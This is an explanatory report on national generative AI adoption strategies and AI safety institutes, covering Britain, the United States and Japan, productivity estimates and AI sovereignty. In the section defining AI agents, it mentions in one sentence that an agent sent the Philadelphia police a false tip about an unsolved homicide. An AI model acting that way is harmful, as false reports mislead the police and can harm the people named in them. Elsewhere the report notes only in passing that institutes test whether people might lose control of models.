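# National strategies for generative AI adoption and the role of AI safety institutes

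## What are national generative AI strategies and AI safety institutes?

A national generative AI strategy is a government's plan for getting people, firms and public bodies to use AI that produces content such as text, images and code. An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI, researches its risks and advises government on them. Britain and the United States launched the first two institutes in November 2023, a year after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, and by the end of 2024 about ten governments had set one up or promised to. Several of these governments were also promoting AI, and in Britain one department is now responsible for both.

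### The basic terms

Generative AI is easiest to recognise by its output: a clerk who has ChatGPT draft the reply to a complaint is using it.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by the American company Anthropic, was a frontier model when the British and American institutes tested it together in November 2024, but newer models have since overtaken it. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 used much the same definition. According to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, an overview from late 2024, they also included narrow systems that could do comparable harm.

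An AI agent plans a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out using tools. Someone who wants a flight can give an agent the dates, and it will search, compare fares, fill in the form and pay. Agents count as generative AI because generative models drive them, but their mistakes affect more than what appears on a screen. One agent recently sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

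Adoption means regular use of AI by people, firms or public bodies, as distinct from building AI models. A council has adopted generative AI if its housing officers write letters with a chatbot every week, but not if it dropped the chatbot after a six-week pilot.

### The tools of an adoption strategy

Governments that want more adoption have seven main tools, and most strategies combine several of them.

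- Use targets put a number and a date on the ambition: say, half of all small firms using AI every week by 2030. They are cheap to announce and worth little unless someone measures use.
- Public-sector rollout starts with the government's own staff. In July 2026 Britain's Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, took the lead on AI adoption across the civil service, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out.
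- Subsidy covers grants, tax relief and state investment. Britain has a Sovereign AI Fund, a state-backed venture unit that invests in British AI companies.
- Computing power can mean public supercomputers or help for private data centres. Britain did the first in 2023, with a £300 million research network, and later added AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres with their own approval processes and access to power.
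- Training teaches civil servants, pupils or people in mid-career to use the systems.
- Data access lets developers and researchers work with public records, such as weather or hospital data, on set terms.
- Changes to rules remove legal obstacles to using or building AI, or settle what the law requires so that cautious firms can go ahead.

Some of these do more for the companies that build AI than for anybody who might use it. The Sovereign AI Fund has backed Ineffable Intelligence, a new model developer, and Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. That may be sound industrial policy, but it doesn't put a working assistant on a nurse's desk. The tools can also fail for ordinary reasons. One of the first big Growth Zone projects ran into trouble in 2026 when OpenAI pulled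 out of a planned campus, citing regulation and the price of energy. (Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, disputed that British rules and electricity prices were prohibitive.)

### Soft law and binding law

A government that changes its rules on AI has to decide whether to make them binding law, which carries a legal penalty, or soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and voluntary agreements that carry none.

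The European Union's AI Act is binding, and the EU's AI Office can investigate a suspected breach, test the model and ask the company to correct the problem. Japan has relied on voluntary guidelines, including its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. In September 2026, US President Donald Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, a very clear example of soft law. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that two months later the administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies.

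Soft law is quick to write and change, which suits a fast-moving technology, but companies can ignore it. In practice, soft law and binding law also overlap. The AI Office draws up codes of practice with AI developers to fill in the detail of the AI Act, so a company may follow a voluntary code because it is the easiest way to meet a binding duty.

### How the institutes began

The British institute grew out of a small team that the government set up in April 2023 to work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* reports that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, got the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to promise the government access to their models before release. The team became the Frontier AI Taskforce and spent the summer and autumn hiring people who could test such models.

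The summit at Bletchley Park took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. The American government announced its institute on the first day, according to ANSI's *NIST Issues Call for Participants in New AI Safety Consortium* (2023). Sunak launched the British institute on the second day, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* called it the world's first. The claim was fair, because the British body already had a chair and researchers and had been working for four months, while the American institute was still a plan. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* proposed building it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

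Others followed in 2024. The European Commission announced its AI Office, which includes a safety unit, in January, and Japan set up its institute early in the year. South Korea and Singapore presented theirs at a second summit, in Seoul in May, where the governments also agreed on an international network of institutes. Singapore gave the job to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre. Canada's institute opened in November. Australia, France and Kenya had announced similar plans by the end of the year.

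### What they were for

The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute three functions. Kore and Dhawan later used the same three to define AI safety institutes in general.

The institute's first task was to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards, harm to society and signs that people might lose control of them. Until then, AI companies had done nearly all such testing internally, and outsiders had no way to verify the results. Only a state can do some of this testing, because judging whether a model would help someone build a chemical weapon requires secret knowledge of how people build them.

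The second function was research, partly because the tests were so immature. The government expected its staff to work on better evaluations, including the problem of testers underestimating what a model can do, and on safety questions that companies were neglecting.

The third was the exchange of information. Developers had no clear channel for telling a government what they had found. Competition law and worries about trade secrets also limited what they could tell each other. The institute was to act as a go-between and, where safe, share its own findings with ministers, regulators, other countries and the public.

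### Why most of them are not regulators

Almost none of these bodies can order a company to do anything. Of the institutes that Digital Watch surveyed, only the EU's AI Office had regulatory authority. The British government ruled out such authority from the start, saying its institute would not write the rules, certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

The best reason for not making the institutes regulators was that in 2023 nobody had a standard for models to meet. The British institute's founding paper acknowledged that evaluations might not reveal the limits of what a model could do or establish that its safeguards worked. Ministers wanted to gather evidence before making rules.

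Access was another reason. Companies were letting testers in voluntarily, and a company has less incentive to share an unreleased model with an office that might fine it. Kore and Dhawan similarly note that an institute without enforcement duties can work with developers more easily. But companies can also withdraw voluntary access.

Existing regulators were also already responsible for some uses of AI, such as those in medicine. Oliver Ilott, then director of the British institute, argued in 2024 that AI risks depend so much on the setting that a single body covering all of them would be "like duplicating government itself". The US institute was based on a presidential order, not a statute, and its parent agency works on voluntary standards.

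Kore and Dhawan also report a less charitable explanation from critics, that an institute lets a government show that it is acting while it puts off stricter law. The sources from 2023 don't settle whether any minister thought that way. The British paper did present the institute's findings as material for future regulation.

### The main institutes and their names

| Place | Present name | Host or parent body | Founded |
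|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Cabinet Office | 2023 |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST, Department of Commerce | 2023 |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | 2024 |
| European Union | AI Safety Unit of the AI Office | European Commission | 2024 |
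| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre | 2024 |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | 2024 |

The British and American entries are current to late 2026. The other four follow Digital Watch's overview from late 2024.

Both of the original institutes have dropped the word "safety" from their names. Peter Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, announced the change to "AI Security Institute" on 14 February 2025. He told a parliamentary committee that the new name better fitted a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Kore and Dhawan describe the institute's new remit as narrower, while the OECD, in *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), describes it as broader and wrongly dates the change to January. Kore and Dhawan have the better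 case, because cyberattacks and chemical weapons were already part of the remit in 2023, as were biased outputs, which the government removed in 2025. The clearest addition was a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office.

The American institute has changed its name twice. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made it the industry's main point of contact in government and added the diplomatic task of resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The institute continued to test for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers.

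The second change was mostly in vocabulary. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, and CAISI became CAISSI. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" replacing "AI". The older abbreviation still appears on the center's web page. Canada's institute is also called CAISI.

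### Why one government runs both

A government can fund both the adoption of AI and the search for its dangers. Ministers in charge of adoption want more people to use AI, while the staff of an AI safety institute want to know what it can do, including things its developers never intended. A government that puts AI agents into its own offices needs that knowledge as much as any other customer does, and it also has to deal with the consequences when criminals use the same models.

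British ministers have gone further and argued that safety policy helps adoption. The British institute's founding paper predicted that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption". Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, said that "safety drives innovation". These predictions were made when the institutes had almost no record to check them against.

The British government has never quite decided how closely to link its AI adoption strategy and its safety institute. The original taskforce worked on both safety and public-sector uses of AI. When it became an institute, the safety work went to the new body, while the search for public-sector uses stayed with policy officials in the technology ministry, Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. In February 2025, the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to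 unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both the institute's new name and a deal with Anthropic to help the economy grow. In July 2026, Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up the technology ministry and moved AI strategy, public-sector adoption and the institute together into the Cabinet Office. Jade Leung is now both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce that drives the national strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

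In the United States, a single center pursues both aims. The first area of focus listed in its March slide deck (NIST, 2026) is supporting AI adoption throughout the American economy.

A safety institute that works closely with policymakers can get its findings to the people who make decisions, but an office with a stake in adoption may go easy on bad news. By November 2026, this had become a practical concern in Washington. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and the center had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared that officials might soften its findings to please the industry. Others thought that working closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. The center has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

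## Why do governments want people and firms to adopt generative AI quickly?

Governments have three main reasons for wanting fast adoption. They expect AI to raise productivity, which has grown slowly across rich countries for years. They hope it will relieve public services that have more work than their staff can handle. They also want AI sovereignty, meaning the ability to choose, run and control the AI their country depends on, and many worry about leaving that to a few foreign companies. Ministers talk mostly about productivity in their speeches, and it is also the motive with the most evidence to check.

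### Spreading a technology or inventing it

Most countries have no company that builds frontier models, so their ministers need a reason to think they will benefit from using other people's inventions. In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, Kendall (2026), Britain's technology secretary, argued from history that the countries that gain most from a general-purpose technology are not just those that make the first discovery but those that adopt it "the broadest and the deepest". In January she had set Britain the goal of becoming the fastest adopter in the G7.

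The academic source of this argument is *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that nearly every industry can use. As Ding explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, technologies only matter once they reach their potential users, who for a general-purpose technology make up almost the whole economy. Above all, a country needs a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each industry.

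*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a collection of reviews, covers the historical cases. Germany had the leading chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States spread chemical processes and machine tools through its factories and pulled ahead. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster through American offices, and the United States had the productivity boom of the 1990s.

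Reviewers of Ding's book mostly accepted this history but doubted how much a minister could do with it. Daniel Drezner objected that people can only tell in hindsight which technologies were general-purpose, and that the payoff may come decades later. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked whether dependence on foreign platforms could hold a country back. Ding also wanted to explain why one great power overtakes another, while Britain's aim in the speeches is faster growth. The winners in his cases were good at inventing things, so the history is a better argument for spreading a technology than for neglecting research.

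### The OECD estimate

At the same summit in June 2026, Reeves, citing the OECD, said that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade (*Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*). The range comes from *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, a working paper that the OECD published in June 2025. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), who wrote the paper, later explained their method in a policy brief, with a note that the views were their own and not necessarily the OECD's.

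They multiply three quantities:

- The gain per task is 30%, an average of the three most precise experimental results. Published studies ran from 14% in customer service to 56% in coding.
- Exposure is the share of tasks that people could do significantly faster with AI. It is 50% to 80% in finance, software and professional services, and about 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction. The lower figures assume the language models of 2023, and the higher ones add software built on top of them.
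- Adoption counts only firms that use AI in their core business, so drafting the odd email is not enough. The economists project it to 2034 at three speeds, taken from the spread of electricity (slow), of computers and the internet (medium) and of mobile phones (fast). In Britain and the United States it reaches somewhere between 30% and about 60%.

As a rough example of the top of the range, suppose AI speeds up half of all tasks by 30% and 60% of firms adopt it. Productivity would then rise by 9% over ten years (0.30 × 0.50 × 0.60), or a little under 0.9% a year. More productive firms also tend to invest more, which raises output per worker further and brings the total close to 1.3% a year. That would match the boost that computers gave the United States in the late 1990s.

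The 1.3-point estimate assumes that AI spreads through core business as fast as mobile phones did, while the 0.4-point estimate assumes that it spreads as fast as electricity did and that the models stay much as they were in 2023. Ministers understandably like this range because it implies that adoption decides how rich a country gets. But industrial structure limits how much a country can gain from adoption. Japan and Italy get only 0.2 to 0.8 points, partly because the most exposed industries make up about 15% of their economies, against 23% of Britain's.

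One weakness of the British figure is that Filippucci and colleagues had no comparable survey of how many British firms use AI intensively, so they inferred the number from the country's skills, digital infrastructure and mix of industries. Reeves also turned the range into "up to £140 billion" of extra output by 2035, an upper limit that is oddly close to the bottom of the range she cited. In an economy of about £3 trillion, 0.4 points a year for ten years comes to roughly £120 billion, and 1.3 points to about £400 billion.

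### Working the calculation

The OECD economists adapted their method from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. The paper gives the best-known low estimate of how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. For small changes, the increase is roughly the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

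To get the first number, Acemoglu started from a 2023 estimate that AI could speed up 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their importance in the economy. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of these within ten years, a proportion taken from a study of image-recognition systems, which leaves 4.6%. For the second number, he used two early experiments, one with call-centre workers and one with writers, in which AI saved 27% of labour costs on average. Labour is a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the overall saving is about 14.4%.

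0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

That is less than 0.07% a year. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) uses the same 19.9% and 27% but quotes a labour share of 57%, which would raise the result only to 0.71%. Acemoglu's estimate has changed little since. In June 2026 he expected about 0.55% over the decade, according to *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

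Merali put newer evidence into the formula and got about 20%, thirty times the earlier figure. In the experiment that supplied this evidence, over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks of about 26 minutes, using either one of thirteen AI models or no AI. Those with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute, which is mostly a measure of speed, and each further year of model progress cut the time per task by another 8%. Merali projected these gains forward and estimated that workers would be 175% more productive on exposed tasks in an average year of the coming decade, then multiplied 19.9% by 175% by 57% to get the 20% result.

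The trouble is that the formula calls for a cost saving, and nobody can save 175% of a cost. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast saves about 64% of the time. With that number the result falls from 20% to about 7%. Merali also dropped Acemoglu's assumption that only some exposed tasks are worth automating, and that choice matters just as much:

| Assumptions | Tasks affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
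|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Twice as many tasks worth automating | 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| All exposed tasks automated | 19.9% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| Merali's time saving on Acemoglu's tasks | 4.6% | 36.3% | 1.7% |
| Merali's time saving on all exposed tasks | 19.9% | 36.3% | 7.2% |
| Merali's time saving on 40% of tasks | 40% | 36.3% | 14.5% |

The last row is hypothetical, but AI progress in 2025 and 2026 makes it less far-fetched than it looked in 2024. Acemoglu's exposure figure dates from before AI agents could do much work by themselves, and his 27% comes from models that are now several generations old. Both inputs should be higher today, so 0.66% looks too low as a central forecast. Merali found that AI helped little with tasks that required outside tools, but the participants had only a text chatbot with limited tool access, so the result is a poor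 guide to current agents.

Better models do much less to settle how many tasks firms will actually hand over, and the table is very sensitive to that.

### What firms and labour markets show so far

National statistics show little effect from generative AI so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on the labour market. American productivity growth has picked up recently, but they attribute this mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026.

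Company executives give a similar account. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of the firms were using AI. Yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on jobs or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, which is just under 0.5% a year and near the bottom of the OECD range. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, so it misses most of this year's progress with agents.

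The effects are small partly because much of this use is shallow. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Official surveys also find that far fewer firms use AI. OECD (2026) puts the share at 20.2% in 2025 across member countries with data.

Studies of particular tools and groups of firms find much larger gains. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *ИИ может добавлять работы* reports that an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% in trials with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Market Business News' *Shared AI tools were linked to higher sales for small online sellers* reports that small Chinese online sellers that took up AI tools on their sales platform had 51.6% higher monthly sales than similar sellers that didn't. Higher sales don't necessarily mean higher profits, however, and some of the extra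 orders may have been taken from competitors, in which case the country gains less than the sellers do.

*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found a positive link between AI adoption and labour productivity across European countries. The study comes from Eurochambres, which lobbies for chambers of commerce, and the link can't fully rule out that productive businesses adopt AI first. The strongest results were for image recognition, which is mostly not generative AI, and process automation.

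The clearest sign of AI's effect on jobs is slower hiring. Under30CEO reported in November 2026, in *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, that Anthropic's economists had interviewed people at 58 of the company's American business customers, and that about two thirds of the firms had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. Only two said that AI had eliminated a role and put somebody out of work, while ten had hired more. A supplier's interviews with its own customers are weak evidence about the whole economy, but they suggest that counting only layoffs would miss part of the effect.

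### Why organisational change may set the pace

A tool can make developers 26% faster and still leave their company about where it was, usually because another step slows the work down. If reviewers still check code at the same speed, faster programmers give them a longer queue. AI can also create work for other people. In a survey of 1,150 American workers that Kommersant describes, 40% had received AI-written material in the past month that was too thin to use, and they spent almost two hours sorting out each case.

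On analytical tasks in Merali's experiment, the strongest models' unaided output earned grades of 5 to 6 out of 7. People using those same models made good drafts worse and averaged about 4.3, no better than people using much weaker models. A government that buys every civil servant the best available model may get less for its money than it expects.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the speed of technical progress, though they consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. For example, AI may well accelerate drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. They want governments to ask whether drug testing itself could become faster and more efficient.

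Anthropic's interviews fit the argument well. In them, the most valuable uses almost always required new processes, roles or reporting lines, while firms that only handed out licences got modest results.

The main counterargument is that AI could remove the obstacles itself. New firms built around AI have no old processes to reorganise and could take business from those that do. In their review of Ding, Wei and Solingen also raise the possibility that AI, unlike earlier technologies, might replace workers so quickly that it drives its own spread. The evidence up to late 2026 favours Kapoor and colleagues, but it would look much the same at this stage if a boom were to follow a long delay, as happened with computers.

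If organisational change is the constraint, the number of AI users is the wrong target. A ministry would learn more by asking how many firms have changed a process and what happened to their output afterwards.

### Public services under strain

The second motive follows from the first but responds to a more immediate problem. A hospital that has a waiting list and can't recruit could use software that saves staff time to treat more patients without a larger payroll. Reeves gave examples of this kind in June. The tax authority was expanding its use of generative AI in customer service, and the health service was introducing "ambient voice technology", which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, so that doctors have more time for patients. The Treasury was starting to use agents for coding and analysis.

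She gave no results for any of these. The £10 billion she mentioned for the health service covers its whole digital programme, so it doesn't measure spending on AI. The organisational problem probably applies even more strongly here. A doctor who saves ten minutes on notes shortens the waiting list only if the clinic books another patient, which may require a free room, a nurse and a change to the appointment system.

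### AI sovereignty after June 2026

The third motive became much easier to argue for in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most capable models. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts that the company disabled them for every customer within hours. At a G7 summit lunch that month with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that if America could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would harm both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it, according to the National Law Review.

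The models were only days old, so few foreign customers can have depended on them yet. But officials had until then discussed dependence on American AI as a risk in strategy papers, and the US government had now shown that it could cut off even allies with an unpublished letter, leaving them no time to prepare. A tax office that runs its helpline on an American model has to take the risk of losing access seriously, even if it has a good contract with the supplier.

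The episode also exposed a weakness in the case for prioritizing the spread of AI over its invention, much as Wei and Solingen had suggested. A country can do without inventing its own models only while foreign developers keep selling it theirs. The more thoroughly it adopts a foreign model, the more it loses when the supply stops, so the first motive for fast adoption works against the third.

The cost of sovereignty depends on how much of it a government wants. The cheapest option is to design public systems that can switch between suppliers, which requires extra engineering and testing but no national model. This protects against losing access to one company's model, but not against an order covering every American supplier.

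A government can go further and run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on computers in its own country. Foreign officials cannot remotely switch off a copy already there. However, the leading open models are Chinese and, according to the National Law Review, some months behind the best American models. Companies subject to American export controls may also take on legal risk by using the Chinese models.

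Building everything at home is the expensive option, and no government outside the United States and China is close to doing so. The two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Many "sovereign" models are adapted from American or Chinese ones. The United Arab Emirates, for example, built K2 Think on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Singapore moved its flagship model to an Alibaba base too. South Korea reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national programme for relying on foreign components. Even projects that avoid borrowed models mostly run on chips from the American company Nvidia.

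Britain is trying to reduce that last dependence slightly. In June, the government announced a £400 million fund to equip its next national supercomputer with new kinds of chips, making the state the first customer for British designs, and a state-owned bank put £150 million into a fund for AI hardware firms. The adoption package that Kendall announced at the same summit was worth just over £200 million.

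## How does Japan use generative AI for economic renewal?

Japan's government hopes that AI will make up for the country's shrinking workforce and that spending on AI will help revive investment and wages. It has passed a law that promotes AI and contains no fines, adopted two national plans within seven months, and started giving its officials a generative AI service. Japan's AI safety institute, J-AISI, cannot order companies to do anything, but ministers gave it several new tasks in July 2026.

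### The problems AI is meant to solve

In both plans, the cabinet named three long-standing problems: a shrinking population, weak investment at home and stagnant wages. Japan's Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy between ministries, gave figures for them in *The State of AI Policy* (2026), a Japanese slide deck. Outside Tokyo, the working-age population has fallen by about a fifth in thirty years, a loss of some 15 million people. Business investment stayed at 80 to 90 trillion yen throughout. Real wages per head rose by about 3%, while American wages rose by about 50%.

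Officials expect AI, robots and self-driving vehicles to take over some work, freeing people for jobs that employers can't fill. Mizuho, a Japanese financial group, estimates that these technologies could save 17.2% of working hours, equivalent to about 12 million workers. Higher productivity should then raise wages, and building data centres should add to investment.

The labour argument is the strongest of these. A country short of workers has more to gain from automation than one with high unemployment, and less reason to fear it. The investment argument looks weak based on the government's figures. The slides show spending on data centres tripling from 0.4 trillion yen in 2024 to 1.2 trillion in 2029, but the extra 0.8 trillion is only about 1% of what Japanese businesses invest each year. Higher wages depend on employers sharing the gains, and the plans offer retraining but little that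 would make employers share them.

Low use of AI is the fourth problem. In a 2024 government survey, 26.7% of people in Japan had tried generative AI, compared with 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China. About 40% of the Japanese who didn't use it saw no need for it in their life or work, and nearly as many didn't know how to use it.

Ministers worry about slow AI uptake partly because they think Japan can't build good AI without using it first. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) calls slow uptake a major bottleneck for Japanese developers. A shipyard that uses AI, for example, can record what its most experienced welders know. A developer can train a better model on those records and sell it to other shipyards, which then produce more data. This works only if companies are willing to share what they know, and many will see it as a trade secret.

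### The AI Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Most of its provisions concern the government. The act established an AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of all cabinet ministers and chaired by the prime minister, and requires a national AI Basic Plan. The government must also support research and shared computing facilities, train people, help write international rules, and issue guidelines for responsible use.

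Companies have a general duty to cooperate with the government's measures but face no fine for refusing. Officials can offer guidance, advice and information. This can still influence companies, because Japanese ministries have long governed through informal guidance and companies often follow it. Foreign developers with little business in Japan have less reason to. Existing laws, such as those on fraud and banking, still apply when people or companies use AI.

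Under Article 13, the government issued voluntary guidelines in December 2025. In them, it asks companies to manage their AI risks, explain how they use AI and respect the people whose data they rely on. It also asks citizens to learn about AI and use it properly.

Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to enforcement. Officials use it to gather information, analyse cases in which AI has violated someone's rights and decide how to respond. They can then press a company to change its product. In the first plan, ministers named deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings of real people) as a subject for these studies. In the second, they wanted the studies to become "more agile". Even if a study finds that a product has harmed people, officials have to find another law to use against a company that ignores their advice.

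The government justified the Act by saying that Japan was behind in AI and that many Japanese people were anxious about it. The science journalist Koiwai (2026) cites a comparison of nine countries in which 59.3% of Japanese people did not trust AI, the highest share, followed by China at 35.4%. A law without fines is an understandable response to Japan's lag because it leaves companies free to experiment, but it does less for people who fear that nobody will hold those companies responsible.

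The government does use binding law for AI when it removes an existing protection, as it has with personal data. In the first plan, ministers promised a bill to make such data easier to use for AI development, and by July 2026 parliament had passed it as Act No. 56 of 2026. The Act lets an organisation give personal data to others without asking the people concerned, provided that the recipients use it only for AI development or similar work that counts as compiling statistics. There are penalties for breaking these conditions.

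The AI Act may also become stricter. It includes a clause on future review, and in the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), ministers promised to keep reviewing the Act as more capable frontier models appear. They didn't say whether they were considering fines.

### From the first plan to the second

The cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan on 23 December 2025 and the second on 14 July 2026. It intends to revise the plan every year, which is sensible when the technology changes this quickly but makes it harder to hold anyone to earlier commitments. Both plans aim to use AI, build it, make it trustworthy and adapt society to it.

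The main difference between them is their attention to agents. In December ministers mentioned agents as a new development. By July they were describing AI as able to make and carry out decisions for a whole organisation, and they put agents at the centre of their adoption plans.

Japan has also set a more ambitious goal, called AI Transformation, or AX. This means organisations redesign their decisions and working methods around AI, rather than adding a chatbot to existing work. If the pace of organisational change limits the gains from AI, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, this is the right goal. The plan includes subsidies and practical help for small firms, and a new team in the Cabinet Secretariat, the prime minister's central staff, is to coordinate reform across ministries. The team could make a difference where old rules require a person to do something that software now does well.

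### What happened to the targets

In early December 2025, Jiji Press's *Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct* reported two targets from a draft of the first plan. The government aimed to raise the share of the public using AI from about a quarter to 50%, and eventually to 80%, and to attract about 1 trillion yen in private investment.

The first plan, which the cabinet adopted in December, contains no target for public use or private investment, and neither does a draft that the Cabinet Office published the same month. Ministers promised to set "appropriate benchmarks" later. Seven months later, the second plan repeated that promise but still included neither the two targets nor any benchmarks.

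The investment target of 1 trillion yen would have been modest anyway. It is a little under $7 billion at 150 yen to the dollar. Private investors put about $286 billion into American AI in a single year, according to the Cabinet Office's slides.

When the cabinet adopted the first plan, the government hoped to produce a road map with an investment target by the following summer, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025). The second plan gives much larger figures, but only as projections in a footnote. The footnote's English translation is muddled, but it seems to put public and private investment by fiscal 2040 at 23.1 trillion yen for AI built for particular industries, 10.5 trillion for AI-driven robots and related machines, and 68 trillion for semiconductors. These projections are a poor substitute for a target because nobody can check them for years and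 no minister has promised to meet them.

The same footnote contains an estimate that faster AI adoption would add 0.2 percentage points to total factor productivity growth. The Cabinet Office's slides, dated the same month, show AI, robots and self-driving vehicles raising labour productivity by 1.3% a year. The two figures measure different things, since output per worker also rises when companies buy more machines. The smaller figure is the better guide to what AI adoption might add, and it is close to the low end of what Filippucci and colleagues estimated for Japan.

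Public use of generative AI in Japan may already have passed 50%. Koiwai reports that a February 2026 survey for the government's Consumer Commission found 55% of people were using it. Of the users the survey then questioned, seven in ten used it at least once a week. Yet the Cabinet Office's slides cite a Microsoft estimate of only 22.5% for the first quarter of 2026. People who answer online surveys probably use AI more than others do, while Microsoft measures the share of the population who actually use AI in daily life. Depending on the measure, Japan had either beaten its first target within about two months of the draft or hadn't reached half of it. A new target would need a definition of use and a regular survey.

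### Specialised AI, robots and sovereignty

Japan cannot realistically outspend American companies on general-purpose models, so ministers want to concentrate on fields where the country already has expertise. The first is vertical AI, their term for AI built for one industry or kind of work. Developers train a general model further on an industry's data or connect it to relevant documents, then build it into the steps of a particular job.

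MUFG, Japan's largest bank, is trying this with the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI. Their system helps staff lend to Japanese companies by organising information about the borrower, running financial simulations and drafting the document managers need to approve the loan. The bank is testing it on real cases, but the Cabinet Office's slides include no results. The example does show the appeal of the approach, because a foreign developer could build a better general model and still know little about how a Japanese bank approves a loan.

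The second field is physical AI, which controls robots, vehicles and other machines. It suits Japan because the country needs help with physical work, such as lifting patients and repairing bridges. Japan also has strong manufacturers of industrial robots, cars, and parts such as motors and sensors.

These strengths may not carry over to the newest machines. The Cabinet Office's slides list nine leading humanoid robots, and none of them is Japanese. Five are American, three Chinese and one Norwegian. Training data is another problem, because robots collect it slowly in the real world. The slides include a partial solution, a platform that generates artificial training data, but it belongs to the American company Nvidia. Ministers want Japan to develop its own basic models for robots and build up domestic robot manufacturers, and they are right to see both as gaps.

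AI sovereignty became a formal aim in July, and ministers divided it into two parts in the second plan. "Strategic autonomy" means that Japan can choose and run its AI without relying too heavily on any one country or company, especially in government, defence and critical infrastructure. "Strategic indispensability" means that other countries need something from Japan, such as semiconductor materials or equipment, which would give Japan leverage if a supplier threatened to cut it off.

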